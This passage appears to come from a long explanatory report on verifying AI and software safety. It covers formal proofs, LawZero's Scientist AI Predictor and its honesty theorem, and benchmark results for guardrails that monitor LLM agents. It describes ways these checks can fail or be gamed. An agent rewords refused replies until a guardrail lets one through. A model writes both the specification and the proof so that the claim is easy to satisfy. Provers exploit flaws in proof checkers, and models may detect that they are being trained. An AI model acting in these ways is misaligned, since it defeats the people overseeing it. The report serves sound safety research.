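Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof uses some of the most advanced mathematics of the twentieth century, but the statement needs only addition, multiplication and whole numbers. To trust a computer-checked proof, a reader only has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, because the checker verifies the proof itself.

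Another famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, takes more work to read because its statement is a list. Finite simple groups are basic building blocks in the mathematics of symmetry. Each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and a reader has to confirm that the formal definition of each family and exception is right. But mathematicians agree on those definitions, and the reader can check them against the literature. The more a proof concerns the physical world, the more facts the reader has to check that can't be looked up.

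| Claim | What people still have to check |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line about whole numbers |
| Classification of finite simple groups | The definitions of all the groups on the list |
| A software library never crashes on a permitted input | The models of the processor and operating system, and whether a crash is the danger that matters |
| Switching off a power line adds at most one percentage point to the risk of a blackout | Line capacities, weather, demand and people's behaviour, plus the definition of a blackout and the limit itself |

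The Anthropic proofs show how many conditions even a claim about software needs. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and only for inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Signal proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the rest of Signal's code library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). These limits are reasonable and anyone can read them, but a user who hears only that AI has verified Signal would probably assume that the proof covers much more.

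Turning fuzz tests into specifications saves people from writing new ones, but the resulting specifications cover only the kinds of failure the tests check for. A banking program can show one customer another customer's balance without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, which occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can't cover these rules until someone writes them down.

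A precise specification can also fail to capture what a program is for. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's June 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, gives an example of recent progress. Researchers used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, then proved that compressing and decompressing a file always returns the original data. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. Claude has since proved that the zlib code in Linux follows the published standard for the format.

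This weakens one of Dalrymple's hopes for the new plan. He wanted AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, partly because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. That advantage lasts only as long as someone other than the model sets the specification, because a model that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a claim that is easy to prove but guarantees very little.

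Cryptography is one of the easier fields to write specifications for. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates production code into Lean, takes specifications from existing mathematical libraries and uses AI systems to complete the proofs. Mathematics already defines the right answer for a routine that multiplies two polynomials, but no comparable library defines harm to a power company's customers.

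Even a good specification has to apply to the code that runs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes this problem in software for the Monad blockchain, where a proof about the design can miss errors in an implementation that departs from it. The company also found that writing precise specifications was enough to expose several bugs that ordinary review had missed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid part of the problem by proving claims about compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler.

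Proofs about code always rest on further assumptions. One sample target in ARIA's call is software that decides which devices on a private network may contact one another. The proof would show that only authorised devices can find and reach the others, including after someone withdraws a device's permission. But it would assume that the network correctly identifies each device and its owner. If the identity service mistakes a thief for the owner of a stolen laptop, the verified software will let the laptop in, as its specification requires. ARIA's call estimates that attacks on software alone account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Most of the damage involves routes these proofs don't cover, such as phishing or a compromised supplier.

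Flaws in proof checkers also matter more now that AI can search for proofs so easily. ARIA's call warns that AI systems searching for proofs will "relentlessly find" flaws in the programs that check them. If a checker accepts one kind of invalid step, an AI rewarded for accepted proofs may discover that step before it finds a real proof. Lean (2026) hosts a website where anyone can submit an independently written checker, because disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. This is a strong defence against programming mistakes, but not against a mistake that every author makes in the same way. The checker is still the part of a gatekeeper that people now have the most reason to trust, because it is small and they can test it against other checkers.

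### Where the plan still depends on reliable AI

ARIA's call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is right for proof search, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it.

Ammann's thesis is more cautious about the plan as a whole. Ammann acknowledges in its open questions that the help ARIA can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". Ammann plans to keep checking whether alignment methods work as models become more capable, and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

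The two statements are compatible because AI does much more in this plan than search for proofs. It also drafts world models, helps people put their wishes into formal language, and looks for edge cases and hidden assumptions that human auditors should examine. A proof checker can't verify that work. If an AI lists 200 situations in which a grid specification might fail but leaves out the one that matters, the list would still look useful, and the auditors might trust the specification more than if they had received no help.

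This dependence is hard to avoid because there is so much to review. Ammann wants a small team of people to be able to direct and audit many more agents. The team needs to understand the specifications and assumptions, though it doesn't need to read 180 million lines of proof. Agents can write specifications and assumptions faster than people can review them. If 50 agents each propose ten changes to a world model in a day, and a careful review takes an hour, ARIA would need more than 60 full-time reviewers to keep up. A smaller team would have to let AI decide which changes deserve a person's attention, and rely on that AI to be honest.

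## June 2026: a formal argument that the Predictor would not deceive

ARIA's plan still needs honest AI for the work that a proof checker can't verify. In June 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that LawZero's way of training the Predictor would very probably make it honest. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on its evidence and assumptions and never on the effects those answers would have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

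The training target is still the Bayesian posterior, which a real network will only approximate. The argument is therefore about whether the network's errors could fit together well enough to act as a hidden plan.

### Recording who said what

The 2025 design already called for recording who said what, so that the Predictor would explain human writing instead of imitating it. Bengio and colleagues now set out requirements for this step, which they call contextualization. Software converts all text into records before training. It keeps one form of words, the factual form, for direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which states only that a particular source said something at a particular time. One of their examples comes from the Flat Earth Society:

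| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| Original text | The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Record for training | In 2025 the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Question left open | Is the Earth constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²? |

The record is true even though the claim is false. In training, the Predictor has to explain why the record exists, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. The rest of the data about the planet makes that very unlikely. A better explanation is that the society's members share a false belief.

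Considering the claim itself, and not just the fact that someone made it, matters most in subjects such as psychology and politics, where nearly all the data are things people said. Otherwise the Predictor might learn only how people talk about those subjects. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to make the best explanations, because one fact can account for many records. For example, a compound's toxicity can explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in several languages. This is an assumption about how training will turn out. The paper also lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no procedure for it.

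In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Bengio he could imagine a model trained on verified facts from the hard sciences either doing well in psychology or "completely falling apart" there. Bengio replied that a failure would show up as probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what he wants when a safety question is hard. That is reassuring only if the Predictor is uncertain about the questions it is likely to get wrong. A Predictor that had learned to treat "true" as "what most experts say" would be confidently wrong wherever most experts were wrong.

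### Training that ignores what answers cause

Suppose two versions of a model estimate the risk that switching off a power line will cause a blackout, one at 3% and the other at 1%. The grid's operators prefer the lower figure because it lets them start a repair. Training on user approval would make the model more like the second version, whether or not 1% was right. Consequence-invariant training would compare both versions only with a fixed set of records. If similar shutoffs had caused blackouts in 3% of past cases, it would favour the version that estimated 3%.

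The rule applies to everything that shapes the Predictor, including which saved version developers release. It therefore bars them from keeping whichever version predicts best once in use, although Bengio and colleagues allow them to add later observations to the data for a new training run.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training on fixed records removes that incentive, but the Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an answer when someone asks about them.

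The paper also defines consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and the past doesn't distinguish them, training must treat them alike. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor steering the number to 10 would push it up from both 3 and −3. But 3 and −3 are mirror images, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry and pushes up from 3 must push down from −3, which means it can't steer to 10 from both.

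It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some hidden goals. A trained Predictor may also break the symmetry by mistake, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the definition.

### From a question to a released answer

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from the Explainer, a trained component that proposes statements worth considering. If the question is about the risk of a blackout, the Explainer might propose that the neighbouring line has a cracked insulator. If the Predictor gives the crack a 10% chance, and puts the risk of a blackout at 40% with a crack and 1% without one, the combined answer is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.9%. The direct answer should also be 4.9%, and training penalises inconsistencies between such probabilities.

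In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the Explainer, the component that proposes ideas, doesn't have to be trustworthy because the Predictor judges each idea. This protects against false statements but not omissions. If the Explainer never mentioned insulators, the Predictor would have little more than its first quick estimate.

Ordinary software then decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have chosen, both with the answer released and with no answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and subtracts:

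excess log-odds = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it.

If the excess reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 10%, the excess would be 1.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would treat this answer and two others as follows:

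| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance of harm with it | Excess log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.35 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Release |

The system releases an answer that adds ten percentage points of risk and withholds one that adds only 0.2. Differences in log-odds behave much like ratios when probabilities are small, so this guardrail has the same quirk as the relative shields of 2018. Designers would need a lower threshold where the risk is already high. They would also need a safe default action for any system that has to act, because the calculation assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice.

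Publishing some forecasts changes the outcome they predict. In the case of the power shortage, a forecast of either 5% or 80% would be accurate once published. In the new design, the surrounding software, rather than the Predictor, chooses between such answers using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lower risk of harm. But the Predictor still has to predict what would happen if the system published each figure, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

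### The theorem

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, over the whole period of use. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this judgement. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into "loss bands", so that those in one band have about the same total error. They then define two quantities:

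- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random initial weights.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band.

Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, training can raise the share of dangerous Predictors to at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all bands therefore has the same limit. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R_shell, if C_bad is a billion or more, the limit is at least 1, which makes it useless. The argument therefore depends on whether both quantities are small.

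The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail must misjudge 100 replies to each user for this to happen. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

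Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The result is still a misleading guide to scale, because a network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that mistook a sympathetic tone for a sign of safety might misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in a million in that band had this fault, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

An appendix replaces independence with geometry. For each band, it gives the limit

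share of dangerous Predictors ≤ exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of independent directions in which a Predictor's errors can point, N is the number of dangerous patterns of error, and Ψ measures how unusual such a pattern is. The two K terms allow for initial weights or training that happen to favour dangerous Predictors.

Suppose there are 10,000 directions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least 5% of its squared error lies in those 100. If errors point in random directions, an average of 1% of the squared error lies in those 100, and the formula gives a share of dangerous Predictors below 10^−89. Even if training multiplied the share of dangerous Predictors by 10^43, it would stay below 10^−46.

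But if the training objective barely penalises errors in those 100 directions, they could easily hold 5% of the total, and dangerous Predictors would be common. The appendix acknowledges that its limit can collapse in this way. Bengio and colleagues require developers to give questions about harm a minimum weight in training, which should help by increasing the penalty for such errors.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for letting harm through, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but such accidents may not be rare. If nearly all the AI actions in the data were harmless, a network might learn the simpler rule that AI actions are always harmless. That rule would fit the data well but fail on harmful actions, which are the ones a guardrail needs to catch.

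### Which premises are proved

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit follows from its premises | Proved | An error in the proof |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | An error in the proof |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar total error | Argued | Finding many in one narrow loss band |
| Training does not favour them much | Argued | Gradients, or other signals that steer training, that reveal which Predictors are dangerous |
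| The Predictor understands factual statements as people mean them | Argued | Different answers to translations or paraphrases of one question |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps the total risk within A_safe | Assumed | Permitted answers that together exceed the limit |

Researchers could refute the claim about rarity by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a search that found none would not establish it. The bands that matter, those that training reaches, are also very hard to sample because a network with random weights is almost never accurate enough to fall in them. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

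The assumption about total risk is substantial. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 0.01%, and twenty answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds, just under a threshold of 0.5. If the effects add up, the chance of harm rises to 23%. This could happen even with a perfect Predictor. Designers could divide a fixed risk budget among the answers, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so using it becomes as safe as using the posterior. But this result does not limit the risk from using the imperfect Predictor that developers will have when they stop training.

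### Harm that the argument leaves out

The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor but leaves out several other dangers. An honest Predictor with too little data or computing power can still make a harmful mistake. People can misuse its answers, and the software around it can turn it into an agent with goals. The evidence may also lack any sign of a hazard, such as a toxic by-product that nobody has measured. The exact posterior then misses the hazard too, and the theorem's test for which Predictors are dangerous relies on that same posterior.

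LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, acknowledges most of these limits. But it also concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which the theorem alone doesn't show. The theorem's bound is the same at every step of training, including the start, when the network's answers are close to random. Such a network has no plan and is unlikely to be dangerous in the theorem's sense, but it would be useless as a gatekeeper. The accuracy a gatekeeper needs depends on a separate assumption, that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions it normally receives.

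The paper leaves adversarial questions for future work. This is the most serious gap for a gatekeeper, because the agent it guards may not stick to normal questions. In the chatbot example, a Predictor with no plan is very unlikely to misjudge 10,000 particular replies. But a chatbot that wanted to do harm could exploit the Predictor's ordinary, uncoordinated mistakes by rewording each refused reply and trying again. If the guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of harmful replies, independently each time, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through.

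Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might find loopholes in it, and that a completely adversarial case is hopeless. He proposes two remedies. The guardrail would use the Predictor's error estimates, already part of the 2025 design, to reject questions it can't answer reliably. LawZero would also train the agent and guardrail as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots. Joint training wouldn't help with agents that other companies have built, which are the ones the guardrail is supposed to check in the near term.

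Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, make the Predictor one safeguard among several. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch interrupts an essential service. Other programs would confirm the agent's permissions and which system it is really connected to. A separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent couldn't interfere with the monitor. This design is a sensible response to what the theorem excludes, because the Predictor doesn't have to withstand an attack alone.

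### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues address an older worry that an AI's answers may not match what the network has worked out internally. They reply that the Explainer's statements are in ordinary language and that the Predictor's probabilities for them must be consistent with each other. In the cracked insulator example, the Predictor couldn't report a 1% risk of a blackout without also changing the figures that give 4.9%, and training penalises such changes if the data don't support them. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might still hold information it can't put into words.

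The paper also considers a posterior that comes to favour a theory containing a malicious agent. It argues that such a theory would predict the harm the agent intends, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This works if the theory describes the agent's plans openly, but not in Xu's scenario, where the theory hides its aims until an important decision. The theorem would not detect this because it measures danger by the posterior. The paper relies instead on a neutral prior, under which it expects such theories to have little weight.

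*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 design, expressed doubt that anyone could construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The 2026 design mostly avoids this problem by using ordinary language, but its developers must show that the Predictor understands that language as people do.

Wiblin was concerned that a Predictor that never acts might share a weakness of earlier language models, which knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. A gatekeeper with that weakness couldn't judge what an agent's next click would do. Bengio answered that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Such records would cover routine clicks well but would help less with an action no agent had tried.

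### What LawZero has tested

The guarantee requires training a Predictor from scratch, and LawZero can't afford to do this at the scale of a frontier model. In the interview, Bengio described plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. LawZero would also fine-tune larger existing models, which would be more capable but would not have the guarantee.

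An early finding complicates the second plan. Most of the open-weight models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after fine-tuning would not show whether LawZero's method had made a model less capable.

As of late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from a trained Predictor or its guardrail, but it did list an experiment on existing models by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues. They masked part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, often answered perfectly. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so a model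 might be able to detect that it is being trained, which is a reason to be cautious about any test of honesty, including the ones LawZero plans.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether ordinary models already have one property that the Predictor needs, which is that a direct answer matches the one calculated from its parts. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked separately for the chance of closure, the chance that one source, a newspaper, is careful, the chance of closure if it is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. With the correct answers, the direct chance of closure, 0.307, equals the combined one, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374.

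Across 90 such problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its combined answers by an average of 0.08 in log-odds, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12, both less than two percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent of the seven models, the gap was 0.37, about three quarters of the 0.5 threshold used above. A substantial part of the inconsistency in Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking repeatedly and averaging the answers would not remove it.

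Combining the answers didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Depending on the model, the combined answer was closer to the truth in only 39–49% of cases. An Explainer would therefore help these models little without further training. The gap between the two answers was more useful as a warning. When it was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. A gatekeeper could use this signal without knowing the right answer, but it would not catch a Predictor that understated the risk equally in both answers.

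## 2025 to 2026: what tests and use show about language models that check other agents

LawZero has published no results from a trained Predictor, but since 2025 other researchers have tested simpler gatekeepers on agents built from language models. Many of these gatekeepers are also language models, like the planned interim version of Scientist AI, and some forecast an action's consequences. Developers report that their gatekeepers stop most harmful behaviour and seldom block anything harmless. The gatekeepers do worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it is unclear how much the forecasts help.

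### Checking actions against written rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guardrail that enforces written policies, such as a company handbook, on agents that use websites. The guardrail has no learned world model. A language model extracts rules from the policy documents and translates them into formal logic. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the rules for that kind of action, uses tools to find out which of their conditions hold, and runs a program that checks each rule. Language models do some of this fact-finding, so the formal check can still rely on a wrong fact.

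Some of the extracted rules are inaccurate or unimportant, so each one has a weight that the system learns from examples. ShieldAgent compares acting with not acting, and the probability of each choice is proportional to

exp(total weight of the rules that the choice obeys).

If an action breaks one rule with a weight of 2 and doing nothing breaks none, ShieldAgent assigns a probability of 12% to acting and 88% to not acting, and it rejects the action because the gap is large. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the probabilities would be 47.5% and 52.5%, and a lenient setting would allow the action. Dalrymple's limit on harm also compares acting with doing nothing, but ShieldAgent's probabilities measure how well each choice fits the rules, not how likely it is to hurt anyone.

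On a benchmark of about 3,000 web-agent runs, ShieldAgent judged 90–92% correctly, depending on the type of attack. It identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. Each verdict took 31 to 34 seconds. GPT-4o with the whole policy in its instructions answered in under seven seconds but was right 73–76% of the time.

The results were less impressive when ShieldAgent supervised an agent live. On the software site GitLab, the share of the agent's completed tasks that followed the policies rose from 23% to 51%, so nearly half still broke a policy.

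### Forecasting what an action will lead to

A rule that considers only the present can miss delayed harm. For example, an agent setting up a software project might change the system version of Python to make the project run. The change works immediately, but other programs may depend on the old version and stop working later.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a world model to catch such cases. Before each action, the model describes in ordinary language how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It then lists any policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. People can read these forecasts, but the knowledge that produces them is still in the model's weights.

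The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent and another company's model, Qwen3-Max, as the checker. On OS-Harm, a set of 100 computer tasks, the checker reduced the number of tasks with a policy violation from 13 to 1. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, it reduced violations from 45% of tasks to 2%. The agent also completed more tasks, because the checker gave it feedback on what to do differently instead of only refusing. Another language model judged whether each task complied, so these results depend on its accuracy. On average, tasks took about three times as long with the checker.

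A third design is much faster because it doesn't generate any text. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done, as a list of numbers. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. The second score is meant for cases where each step looks routine but the steps together do harm, such as when an agent exposes an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and later creating a public link.

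To teach the network about early warning signs, Lin and colleagues label the steps before a hazard as partly dangerous. A step k steps before the hazard has the label

exp(−(k − 1) ÷ ρ),

where ρ controls how quickly the warning fades. With ρ = 2, the step just before the hazard has a label of 1, and the step three before it has a label of 0.37.

DreamGuard's designers set the alarm threshold using runs known to be safe. Suppose they have 99 such runs and will accept false alarms on 5% of safe runs. They take the highest danger score from each run, sort the 99 scores and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new safe run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, but only if it comes from the same source as the other 99. The designers trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept the same thresholds on three others.

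| Guardrail and test | Harmful behaviour stopped or found | Harmless behaviour flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, its own benchmark | 90% of broken rules found | 4.8% of runs | 31–34 seconds per run |
| SafePred, OS-Harm and WASP | Violations fell from 13% to 1% of tasks, and from 45% to 2% | 4.5% of steps (WASP only) | About three times as long per task (OS-Harm) |
| DreamGuard, SafetyDrift | 96% of unsafe runs | 3.7% of runs | 0.03 seconds per check |
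| DreamGuard, three other benchmarks | 74–77% of unsafe runs | 10–29% of runs | 0.02–0.03 seconds per check |
| SafePred, as DreamGuard's developers tested it | 15–38% of unsafe runs | 1–44% of runs | 7–19 seconds per check |

SafePred's results in the last row are far worse than those its own developers reported. The original tests let the agent revise its action, while the later ones only counted alarms, which may explain part of the difference. DreamGuard's developers also had an interest in SafePred doing badly. Still, DreamGuard itself performed worse outside the benchmark it had learned from. Any of these guardrails is therefore likely to do worse on a new job than in its developers' tests, unless someone has adjusted it for that job.

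### Whether the forecasts help

SafePred's developers removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the agent had no violations with the full system, three with the version that lacked long-term forecasts, and three with no guardrail. A difference of three tasks out of 44 could easily be due to chance.

The effect on useful work was smaller than the paper suggests. Chen, Liao and colleagues list a completion rate of 35% for the full system on these 44 tasks, but 35% is the rate for all 100 tasks. Their other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, with the full system. It completed ten without the long-term forecasts and ten with no guardrail.

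In a separate test on recorded steps, SafePred classified 90.6% correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety model that makes no forecasts, scored 89.4% and flagged fewer harmless steps, 2.5% compared with SafePred's 4.5%.

DreamGuard provides better evidence that a learned world model can help. On one of the unfamiliar benchmarks, the full system stopped 77% of unsafe runs and flagged 10% of safe ones. A version that scored the present situation without predicting the next one stopped 76% but flagged 25%. Adding prediction therefore barely changed the share of unsafe runs stopped, but it removed more than half of the false alarms. However, nobody can read DreamGuard's world model, so an engineer who disagreed with a verdict could not inspect the assumptions behind it. On the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model is close to a trained black-box simulator, one step above having no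 world model.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts more directly. They ran the same agents without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, and with forecasts as a gate that could block an action until the agent revised it. In most of the tests, one model acted as both agent and forecaster. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work.

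| Agent | No forecasts | Forecasts as advice | Forecasts as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

The gate made all four agents safer, but advice made two of them less safe. This supports a basic premise of gatekeeping, that the agent should not decide whether to follow the checker. The agents asked for advice in only 25–47% of tasks. When they asked, they usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one. In one recorded case, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as a reason to go ahead without further checks.

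The gate's benefits did not carry over to IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. On average, the gate used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on office work and three times as many on household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts. With Qwen as the agent, replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts gave a safety score of 90.1 but a completion score of only 13.7, and an agent that finishes almost nothing has few opportunities to break a rule. These results suggest that much of the gate's benefit comes from interrupting the agent, whatever the forecast contains. They also mean that a safety score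 is hard to interpret without the completion score.

In another variation, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real outcome instead of the forecast. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, so errors in predicting the next step were not the main obstacle. An action can have a harmless immediate result and still lead to a violation several steps later, and the forecasting models were generally worse at predicting risks further ahead.

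Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If 95% of steps are safe, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but catches none of the unsafe steps. Zhao and colleagues found that some models with fairly high accuracy missed many of the risky steps. Tests of a gatekeeper therefore need to measure the share of harmful actions it catches separately from its overall accuracy.

### False alarms and delays

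Real agents may behave harmfully much less often than agents in a benchmark. In one benchmark, DreamGuard stopped 77% of unsafe runs and flagged about 10% of safe ones. If a company used it with the same error rates on 10,000 runs, of which 100 were unsafe, it would stop 77 unsafe runs and raise about 970 false alarms. A person who reviewed every alarm would find that 93% were false, and might start approving flagged runs without much thought.

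False alarms add up over a long task, as do refusals for lack of a proof. A guardrail that wrongly flags 4.5% of safe steps would interrupt about 60% of harmless 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. An agent can often recover by choosing another action, as SafePred's did. But if people have to resolve each alarm, they will lose much of the time they saved by using an agent.

The drawbacks are greater for robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails for AI agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. One of them, EMBGuard, raised false alarms on 27% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plans, and the agent completed 45% of those tasks instead of 62%. Adding the view from the agent's camera reduced false alarms to 18% but made the guardrail less sensitive to attacks. Another guardrail, RoboSafe, made the agent about 20 times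 slower. A moving machine would need a backup controller during such a delay.

### Trying to verify the checker

Benchmarks test a guardrail on examples, so they have the same limits as tests of the agent. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They studied classifiers, models that score a text from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and flag the text if the score is above a threshold.

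A classifier first turns the text into a list of numbers, x. Its last layer then calculates

score = σ(w · x + b),

where w and b are numbers learned in training and σ is a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 texts known to be toxic and drew a box around them. They then asked whether every point in the box would have a score above the threshold.

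Because the score rises with w · x, the lowest score in a box is always at one particular corner. Suppose the score is σ(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest score is σ(1), or 0.73, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. If the threshold is 0.5, this single calculation proves that the classifier will flag every point in the box. If x₁ could be as low as 0, the lowest score would be σ(−1), or 0.27, and the proof would fail.

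The researchers trained three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every version of the box test failed for all three. In ordinary testing, the Llama classifier had reached 98.5% accuracy on 200 texts and missed no toxic text.

A box can fail even if no toxic text can get through, because the failing corner may be a part of the box that no real text reaches. But when Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts they had used to draw the boxes, some toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.07, so the weaknesses were real. Running the classifiers on those texts would have exposed them without the need for a proof.

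Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds of points and calculated how much of each cloud the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless texts, the figures were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. GPT-2 was the least accurate of the three in ordinary tests, so a high figure does not reliably indicate a good classifier. The figure also depends on how well a bell-shaped cloud describes toxic text.

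Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100% and GPT-2's to 98%. But the paper's accuracy figures imply that at those thresholds BERT flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83. Hatfield-Dodds raised the same problem about models of DNA, where a guarantee is easy to get by treating nearly everything as dangerous.

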